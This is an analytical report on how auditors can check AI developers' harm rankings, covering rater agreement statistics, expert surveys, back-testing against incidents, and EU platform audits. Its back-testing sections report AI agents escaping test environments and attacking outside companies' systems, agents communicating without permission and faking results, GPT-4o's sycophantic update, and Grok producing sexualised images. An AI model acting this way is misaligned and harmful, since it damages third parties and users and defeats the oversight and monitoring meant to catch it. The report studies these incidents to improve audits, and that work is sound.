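To test the ratings themselves, the auditor can ask a second panel to rate the same harms without seeing Larkfield's answers. The panel should have the same descriptions and evidence as Larkfield's staff. Otherwise, the two groups' ratings may differ only because they read different things.

The percentage of harms on which the panels agree can be misleading. Suppose both sort ten harms into "severe" and "not severe". They agree that one is severe and seven are not, and they disagree about the other two. That is 80 percent agreement, but two panels would often agree by chance when most harms aren't severe.

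*Krippendorff's alpha* is a statistic that corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The panels gave 20 verdicts in total, 4 "severe" and 16 "not severe". Two verdicts drawn at random from the 20 would differ about 34 percent of the time (2 × 4 × 16 ÷ (20 × 19)). The panels disagreed on 20 percent of the harms, so alpha is 1 − 20 ÷ 34, or about 0.41. If they had agreed that four harms were severe and four were not, and disagreed about the other two, alpha would have been 0.62 with the same 80 percent agreement.

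An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree systematically. By convention, 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions. For ratings from 1 to 5, analysts use a version of alpha that treats a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 4 and 5.

If alpha is low, small differences in the ranking mean little, so the auditor could treat neighbouring harms as tied. Larkfield's ratings may still be right, since the second panel may be the one making mistakes. The auditor could ask both groups for their reasons wherever their ratings differ by two levels or more.

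### How far experts agree about AI harms

Raters agree fairly well when they can find the answer in the text they are scoring. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored reports on the evaluation of AI models. Pairs of volunteers gave the same score to 85 percent of 390 items. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.75 for reports published when a model was released and 0.83 for later reports.

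*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports generally strong agreement among people who rated how harmful AI models' responses were. They disagreed most often about whether a response was mildly harmful or not harmful at all, and hardly ever gave the same response ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

It is harder to judge how bad a situation could become. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 AI incidents involving children and checked agreement between researchers on 150 of them. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on how the AI had failed and on whether an incident belonged among the worst cases.

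The most worrying result for an auditor comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the five-point scales and discussing their differences. They then separately rated each response on how severe any harm from it could be, how likely that harm was, and six measures of quality.

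Their alpha was about zero for both severity and likelihood. Jafari and colleagues also calculated the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses. It was 0.186 for severity and 0.161 for likelihood, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Responses to suicidal users were among those the psychiatrists disagreed about most. Severity and likelihood ratings were also correlated at 0.914, so the psychiatrists may have been recording one overall impression of danger twice. If Larkfield's raters did the same, multiplying the two ratings would mostly count that impression twice.

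In interviews, the psychiatrists gave quite different reasons for their ratings. One first considered whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make a person close the chat and never seek help. The third gave most weight to the user's culture and circumstances, which the AI couldn't know. More practice with the scale might not have changed these views.

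Three psychiatrists are a small group, and the numbers may overstate their disagreement. Their ratings typically differed from the average by about half a point. If most of the responses were similarly safe, even small differences between raters would produce a low correlation, for the same reason that alpha fell in the ten-harm example. Still, the psychiatrists had to imagine what a person would do after reading each response, which is much closer to the work of building a harm register than scoring a report is.

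A larger panel would produce steadier averages. Averaging the three psychiatrists' severity ratings raised the correlation from 0.186 to 0.406, and by the standard formula, reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "excellent", would take about 14 similar raters. A panel of that size would be expensive for a register of 30 harms. Jafari and colleagues also object that an average of incompatible views may be a position no expert holds. The auditor should therefore look at individual ratings and reasons as well as the average.

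Saeri and colleagues' survey is the best recent evidence on how experts rank harms across society. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 AI risks in three rounds, each rating only the risks they knew about. Between rounds, they saw the group's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own answers, a method called a Delphi study. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels, so someone who was unsure could put 60 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if current practices continued.

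| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so their order by average severity means very little. Ranking them by chance of catastrophe changes the order, and competition falls from joint first to fourth. The experts disagreed most about how much probability to assign to catastrophic outcomes, and two experts with the same average could have very different views about the worst case.

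The scale itself was part of the problem. It puts a permanent authoritarian takeover in the same top level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths. A loss of $50 billion fits no level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. The researchers also caution that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

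The survey would be a poor substitute for the missing severity benchmark in an audit of Larkfield, because it asked experts about AI across the whole world. They ranked overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, 20th out of 24 for severity, though it came eighth when they chose the risks that concerned them most. A company whose staff earn bonuses for keeping lonely people talking should probably rank emotional dependence much higher.

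### Estimating losses instead of rating them

A developer could avoid ordinal ratings by estimating actual quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each model multiplies four numbers to give an expected loss per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

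For example, 100 gangs that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 4 percent of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $40 million a year.

Murray and colleagues first used past attacks and expert review to estimate each number for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges and multiplied them to produce a distribution of possible losses.

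The experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1. Differences also grow when the numbers are multiplied together. If two experts agree on the chance of success but one gives figures 2.2 times as high for each of the other three numbers, that expert's total will be more than ten times as high.

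Nine experts are too few to cover thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For ransomware, its probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but some of its quantity estimates were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' expected increase in total risk from AI could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. For two other kinds of attack, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI available in late 2025 reduced the risk. This was partly because their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which removed some of the very large losses from the average.

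Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their method is still useful to an auditor because it shows where people disagree. Two experts who rate ransomware 3 and 4 may not know why they differ, but if one expects 100 gangs and the other expects 300, they can look for evidence on the number of gangs. The ranges also show which harms can't yet be ranked. If the estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, a developer has little basis for ranking a $40 million risk above a $15 million one.

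This kind of modelling doesn't replace a severity scale for a whole register. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues counted only economic harm, leaving out psychological harm and deaths. Larkfield could use their method to compare leaked passwords with deleted data, but to compare either with the suicide filter, it would first have to put a monetary value on a life.

### When raters agree and are wrong

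Two panels can agree perfectly and both be wrong, because alpha measures only whether their ratings match. If both rate slow harms two levels too low, their agreement will be as high as if they had rated those harms correctly.

AI models can agree on an estimate without their agreement proving much. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in an earlier survey.

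Kauk doesn't regard the models' more consistent answers as independent judgements, because the models probably learned from much of the same text, including published surveys of experts. The models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources in 18 percent of their explanations. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, and Kauk notes that shared training data or similar training methods could explain this. If Larkfield used one AI model to rate its harms and the auditor used another to check the ratings, the two models might agree because they were trained on the same data or in similar ways.

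Human panels can share mistakes too. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to picture a severe cyberattack than a gradual change in society, which could raise a whole panel's ratings of sudden harms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety, so a panel of excellent engineers might all overlook the same danger.

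A mistake that affects every harm equally may not matter much for the ranking. If both panels rate everything one level too severe, for example, the dominance test gives the same results. Mistakes are more serious when they affect only some harms, such as those that develop slowly or fall on people unlike the raters.

The auditor can make shared mistakes less likely by choosing a second panel with a different background from the first. If Larkfield's engineers and a group of crisis counsellors independently give emotional dependence a 4, their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two groups of engineers. The auditor can also add a few harms whose frequency is known, without telling the raters which ones they are. If a panel badly misjudges those harms, its other ratings deserve less trust, but a panel that gets them right may still be wrong about harms that have never happened.

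## Checking the ranking against harms that later occurred

Events after a product's release can reveal mistakes that two panels share, because those events don't depend on anyone's opinion. *Back-testing* means checking an old forecast against later events. To back-test a harm register, the auditor takes last year's version and lists the harms that occurred during the year, along with near misses (events that could easily have caused harm but didn't). The auditor then checks whether the register included each one, how it was ranked, and whether the information available at the time supported that rank.

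### A year later at Larkfield

The auditor has to use the register from the start of the year, because Larkfield may have raised a rating after something went wrong. Suppose Larkfield had kept the order it got by multiplying its ratings, which put leaked conversations first, followed by emotional dependence, deleted data and the suicide filter. Four events then occurred during the year.

| Event | Place in last year's register | What Larkfield's files showed beforehand | Finding |
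|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters use recordings of voice calls to imitate users and ask their families for money | Missing | News reports of the same fraud with a rival's product | Never listed |
| The coding agent deletes data at 40 firms | Third | Tests in which it deleted the wrong file once in every 200 tasks | Ranked too low |
| Intimate conversations leak | First | A security hole that engineers twice put off fixing | Ranked properly, badly controlled |
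| The suicide filter fails for 40 minutes one night, with no known harm | Last | Two earlier failures that lasted a few seconds | Ranked too low |

A missing harm or an undeserved rank counts against the process the auditor is judging. The leak does not count against it, because Larkfield had put the leak at the top of the list and then failed to act. That is a serious failure of mitigation, but it isn't a reason to change the ranking.

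A harm rated unlikely may occur even if its rating was right, so a group of ratings gives better evidence than a single one. If Larkfield gave each of 20 harms a 5 percent chance of occurring within a year, about one should occur in that time. If the ratings were right and the harms independent, the chance of five or more occurring would be about 1 in 400. Five would suggest that Larkfield's ratings were generally too low, even if it had a good excuse for each.

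Checking the ranking against harms that didn't occur works less well. If a top-ranked harm never occurs, Larkfield may have overrated it, or its safeguards may have prevented it. The auditor can't observe what would have happened without the safeguards.

### What a clean record can prove

Larkfield might point out that it has found no case of its chatbot encouraging self-harm in a million conversations. If the chance per conversation is *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations are all clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor looks for the largest *p* that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time:

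(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The result is a 95 percent upper bound. For a million conversations with no cases found, the bound is 3 per million, so a service with a billion conversations a year could still have 3,000 cases annually.

The bound also holds only if Larkfield notices every case. If it detects only one in ten, the bound rises to 30 per million. The auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting invented examples in the logs. If Larkfield's monitoring team finds 5 of 50, it probably detects about a tenth of real cases. But with so few examples, the true detection rate could be from about 3 to 22 percent, and at 3 percent the bound would be about 90 per million.

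Conversations often aren't independent either. If 10,000 people account for the million conversations, and the harm depends mostly on the user, Larkfield has closer to 10,000 independent observations. The bound would then be about 3 per 10,000 people. Replacing the model also weakens the evidence, because the new model may cause harm that the old one didn't.

For a disaster that would strike everyone at once, the natural unit of observation is a year, and the auditor has very few years of data. The shortcut fails with so few observations, so the table uses the exact formula.

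| Years without the disaster | Highest annual probability still compatible with that record |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 3, the chance of three years without a catastrophe is 99.7 percent under the first estimate and 30 percent under the second. Three such years are therefore only weak evidence about which developer is right.

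Near misses help a little in checking the ranking. If Larkfield expected its suicide filter to fail once in ten years and it failed three times in one year, the likelihood rating was wrong even though nobody died. But short failures don't show how often a long one would happen, or how many people it would kill.

Back-testing works much better for frequent events. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, examined 122 test runs of seven models. According to Scientific American, it found actions outside the intended scope of the test in 10 runs, or 8 percent. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate was probably between 4 and 15 percent, so a developer that had predicted less than 1 percent for tests like these would have been clearly wrong. Nine of the ten runs involved one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so the average is a poor guide to the other six. The rate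 in tests also doesn't show how often models take such actions in ordinary use.

### The update that flattered people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, behaviour called *sycophancy*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

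OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, researchers were studying emotional reliance, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophantic behaviour. But no pre-release test measured sycophancy, and nobody had told the expert testers to look for it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly concerned malicious users.

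This looks like a harm that OpenAI knew about but ranked too low. It could instead be called a failure of control, since managers overruled a warning. But there was no test for the harm and it could not block a release, so good user ratings were always likely to outweigh it. OpenAI's remedy also amounts to a change in ranking, because it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative.

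OpenAI has a partial defence. It says people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. If so, a low severity rating might have been reasonable in early 2024 but out of date by April 2025. An auditor could check this by comparing the dates of any ratings with monthly figures on how people used the product.

### Grok's image tool

At the end of December 2025, people on the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to estimates cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. X restricted the feature on 8 January.

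The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and mitigate the risks of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a risk. On that evidence, X never listed the harm from Grok's image tool. Whether the law required X to list it depends on whether Grok counts as part of X's service or a related system, and Vergnolle argues that it must be one or the other. An auditor checking X's reports against later harms could criticise the omission without settling the legal question, because people were using Grok inside X.

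X did list the spread of child sexual abuse material in general. One report called this a "highly adversarial area" but classified it as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. At least 23,000 such images followed. X seems to have assumed in its rating that the safeguards worked, so it may have understood how grave the harm was but badly overestimated its controls. If the report had given ratings with and without safeguards, an auditor could tell whether X underestimated the harm or overestimated the controls.

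There is also evidence of poor control. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. The case therefore includes all three kinds of failure, and a single label would leave out much of what auditors can learn from it.

In January 2026, the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and mitigated Grok's risks, and whether it had sent a special risk report before adding features that critically affected its risks. The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images* notes that opening a case doesn't prejudge the result. The investigation was still open in early December.

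The duty to report before release could be very useful for back-testing, because it produces a dated forecast that the company can't revise after a harm occurs.

### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May, already covered cyber offence and loss of control, so OpenAI had, in broad terms, listed the harm and treated it as severe.

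OpenAI seems to have ranked this harm properly but controlled it badly. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had systems for monitoring its models' reasoning but didn't run them on these tests. When OpenAI tried them afterwards, it found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The answer may change if the auditor looks for a more specific entry, such as "a model attacks an outside company during a safety test". OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not these tests, which suggests it thought the tests were less dangerous. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own work that month, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". The auditor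 should therefore decide how specific an entry has to be before starting the back-test. Otherwise, nearly any incident will match a broad category that the developer ranked highly.

OpenAI also had relevant information before July. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. Larkfield's cancellation messages similarly reached the marketing team but nobody responsible for the register.

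Outside information may also have been available to OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An auditor would need the date of each incident, because OpenAI could have known only about the earlier ones.

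METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 joined the attack. Because there was so much material, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and it warns that these agents were often unreliable.

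The investigation is much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI's risk process. It concentrated on one week in July and excluded earlier incidents in training, as well as OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. An auditor would still need to know how OpenAI had rated these tests in May and who heard about the early signs. METR's later agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

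A record with no known incidents can be badly misleading, as Anthropic's case shows. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Until then, it knew of no case in which a model had entered an outside organisation's systems during those tests. Zero cases in 141,006 runs would give an upper bound of about 21 per million. The review found six such runs, or about 43 per million, which is twice that bound. The bound was too low because nobody had been detecting the cases, not because the formula was wrong. The runs also weren't independent, since four of the six affected the same organisation.

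Even that review missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, that the company discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' values, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access open. By September, it was also blaming "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. An auditor who had classified the incidents in July solely as control failures would have had to revisit that classification and check whether Anthropic's register included reckless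 behaviour by its models.

### Judging without knowing the outcome

*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an event was easier to predict than it was once you know it happened, can make a back-test unfair. OpenAI says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have triggered a faster response. A report of agents leaving messages for each other looks like an obvious warning after an attack, but in May it may have looked like many other strange observations that were not followed by harm.

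The best remedy is to use reviewers who don't know the outcome. Larkfield's auditor could give three outsiders the files on 12 harms as they stood at the start of the year, without saying which harms had since occurred. If the reviewers also rank data deletion low, Larkfield's rank was probably reasonable. If they all rank it near the top, Larkfield missed something that was fairly clear from its files. Several reviewers are better than one because experts disagree so much about severity.

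Whoever prepares the files can reintroduce hindsight by choosing documents that now look important. The auditor should therefore set in advance a rule for selecting documents, such as including everything the risk team received in the previous six months.

It is harder to find reviewers who haven't heard of a famous incident. Few AI experts could assess X's reports without thinking of Grok. The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people, which took effect in December 2026, makes the harm seem even more obvious. The auditor could change names and details, but would probably learn more from near misses that never reached the news.

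### Reasons to find fewer incidents

If an auditor marks a developer down for every incident it records, the easiest way for the developer to improve its rating is to stop looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and the two affected organisations it first managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. An auditor who only counted incidents would rate Anthropic below a developer that never searched.

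Developers also have reasons to withhold what they find. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had taken over a German-language wiki and other websites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public.

The auditor can reduce this incentive by judging how the developer searches for harms and what it does with the results. Reporting a near miss and then correcting a rating should count in the developer's favour. If recorded incidents fall by half while the number of users doubles, the developer should have to explain why. Planted examples also help show whether a low count reflects fewer harms or poorer detection.

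Outside investigators face a milder version of the same pressure. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

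### What reporting laws supply

Mandatory reports could make auditors less dependent on what developers choose to disclose, but so far they cover a narrow range of events. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). At a hearing in August 2026, a state official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. An auditor who relied on these reports would therefore have missed one of the year's most serious AI incidents. The European code's reporting duties are broader.

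The state's reporting form also lacks much of the information needed for a back-test. The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't require the number of times people had used the model, which an auditor would need to calculate a rate, or the rating the developer had given the harm beforehand. The public may never see the full reports, since the law's transparency measures don't provide full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). An auditor would probably have to ask the developer for its own copies.

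Another California requirement may be more useful because it produces dated forecasts. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. If a developer had described its safety tests as low-risk in a spring summary, an auditor could compare that with what happened in July.

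Public databases can help the auditor find incidents that a developer hasn't mentioned, but their entries go out of date. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry dated 1 September, refers to three affected organisations and attributes the incidents to misconfigured tests. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and criticised the models' reasoning.

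Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident should trigger a new review, and that audits should cover models a company uses only internally. Under this proposal, an auditor would have examined OpenAI's process soon after July rather than at the next scheduled audit. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. To be useful for back-testing, the log should also record how many times the developer had run the system and how the developer had rated the harm the day before the incident.

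## What happened in sustainability reports and online platform audits

Auditors in two other fields already judge how companies identify and rank the harm they do, without an agreed scale of severity. Some audit large EU companies' reports on their effects on people and the environment. Others audit the biggest online platforms' assessments of the dangers of their own services. The platform audits are the better guide to AI because they require more of the auditor, and because anyone can read the auditor's conclusion on each legal duty.

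### Sustainability reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to report both how they affect society and the environment and how sustainability issues affect their finances. The first reports, covering the 2024 financial year, came out in 2025. Under the EU's reporting standards, as under the UN's Guiding Principles, companies rate harm by its scale, its scope and whether it can be undone. For harm that hasn't happened yet, they also consider likelihood. Each company sets its own cut-offs for which effects matter enough to include, so similar companies may report different effects.

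An auditor then gives limited assurance on the report, including the process the company used to choose its contents. This is close to auditing a harm register, though limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance. The requirement will probably stay at limited assurance, because EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to drop the option of requiring reasonable assurance later. They also agreed to limit the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover.

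### What the Digital Services Act asks of auditors

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that come from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must consider four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
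- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must consider severity and probability, but the law contains no scale for either, so a platform that finds both counterfeit medicine and false rumours about an election must decide for itself which is worse. Article 35 then requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks.

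Under Article 37, the platform hires an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it has complied with these and other duties, and later publishes the auditor's report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and give one of three conclusions on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why.

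For the risk assessment, Article 13 of these rules pairs questions about the platform's steps with questions about its results.

| Steps | Results |
|---|---|
| How did the platform identify its risks? | Did it identify them appropriately? |
| How did it consider the probability and severity of each risk? | Was the assessment appropriate? |
| How did it decide which new features needed an assessment before launch? | Did it pick the right features? |

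An auditor who answered the questions on the right would come very close to providing outcome-based assurance. The rules also help auditors gather evidence for this, because platforms must give them access to data, staff and premises, and auditors must ask whether the platform tested its assumptions with the people most affected. Auditors may also read other platforms' risk reports, which would help them write an expected-harm list. If three video services have listed dangerous stunts that children copy, the auditor of a fourth can ask why its list doesn't include them.

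The rules are much less helpful on criteria. They don't explain what makes a severity rating "appropriate", and they tell auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance. An auditor could take this as permission to judge a platform by the platform's own standards.

When the Commission consulted on a draft of the rules, the German think tank SNV, in *Auditing platforms under the DSA*, criticised the use of benchmarks and metrics for probability and severity. It suggested describing risks as standard scenarios instead. For example, every social network could assess what would happen if a false voting date spread two days before an election. Readers could then compare how the networks reasoned about the same event, even if they disagreed about how bad it would be.

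### Nineteen audits, mostly of procedure

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them. Albert reviewed all 19 in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether the platform had documented a process for assessing risks, linked the risks to safeguards, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law's formal requirements.

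Most conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive or positive with comments. X was the only platform to receive a negative one. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok issued disclaimers, because the Commission was investigating those services.

The auditors' recommendations were mostly about procedure too. At AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment. According to Albert, they didn't say that any particular feature should have had one, because that would have required deciding what counts as a critical impact.

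An auditor taking the same approach would write a mild report on Larkfield, which launched voice calls without reviewing them, and would recommend a policy on new features. In outcome-based assurance, the auditor would also report that Larkfield should have reviewed voice calls before launch and that its register omitted the fraud they made possible.

Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined the auditors' criteria. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criteria, sometimes adding definitions from Facebook's owner, Meta. EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, and in its report EY made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. At YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons behind the probability and severity ratings, but it is unclear whether EY questioned any of them.

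Holznagel objects that such an audit tests whether a platform complies with its own interpretation of the law. An audit that relies on an AI developer's own definition of "severe" has the same problem.

Publishing a company's definitions is still useful. The Facebook audit showed that Meta interprets "without undue delay", in the rule on handling complaints, as 72 hours, so anyone who thinks that is too slow can now challenge a specific limit. An audit of a harm register could at least make the developer's severity levels public.

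### Why the auditors held back

The auditors had reasons to be cautious. They had to reach reasonable assurance about new duties with no settled benchmarks, so a firm view on whether a platform had correctly rated its effect on elections would have been largely their own judgement. In a later audit, *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO similarly calls risk assessment "inherently judgmental" and warns that different acceptable ways of measuring the same thing can give materially different results.

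Holznagel accepts that auditors would become more subjective if they interpreted the law themselves, but considers this an advantage. In Holznagel's view, the meaning of "diligent" should emerge from disagreement among auditors, platforms, regulators and others, much as lower courts disagree before the law settles. That could work for a vague duty that stays in force for decades, but the first few companies audited could fail under an interpretation that nobody later adopts.

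The disclaimers had a different justification. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor hadn't seen. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if they passed a platform and the Commission then found against it.

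In its Facebook audit, EY left out 14 duties on these grounds, including the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. Meta hadn't withheld anything, since EY reported that the company cooperated fully. The omissions also left gaps where an audit would have been most useful, because regulators tend to investigate where they suspect a problem.

The audit rules partly support both sides. They allow an auditor to report that reasonable assurance was impossible, but they also treat outside signs of trouble as grounds for "reasonable doubts", which require the auditor to carry out tests. Holznagel argues that an open investigation is one of those signs. If so, an investigation should lead to more testing, even if the auditor still can't reach a conclusion.

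Evidence that a regulator holds and the auditor hasn't seen can matter, but auditors never see everything, and an auditor with access to a platform's staff, data and internal documents may know things the regulator doesn't. An auditor would have a stronger reason for a disclaimer if it had tested the platform's risk assessment and found the evidence too thin or contradictory to support a conclusion.

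### A more critical audit of X

X's first auditor, the consulting firm FTI, didn't follow the industry body's advice. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave conclusions on the company's risk assessment in the *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024).

FTI gave a negative conclusion on Article 34(2), which requires a platform to consider how its own design and policies affect each risk. It found that X's assessment didn't make clear how recommendation systems, content moderation or advertising influenced the risks X had identified. X said it had assessed its data practices in a separate document, but FTI never saw that document.

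FTI also objected that X counted its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under this policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI expected X to consider the risk from leaving the posts up as well.

For illegal sales, X listed five risks and five controls but didn't connect any control to a particular risk. It then halved its rating for the remaining risk without showing why the controls justified this. FTI could see that the lower rating lacked support without knowing how bad illegal sales are, which makes this the most useful finding for an auditor of AI harms. FTI found the same problem in many of X's other ratings.

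An AI developer could make this mistake too. Larkfield might halve its estimate of how likely conversations are to leak because it trains its staff in security and publishes a transparency report. The auditor could ask which leaks the training would prevent, and how the report would prevent any.

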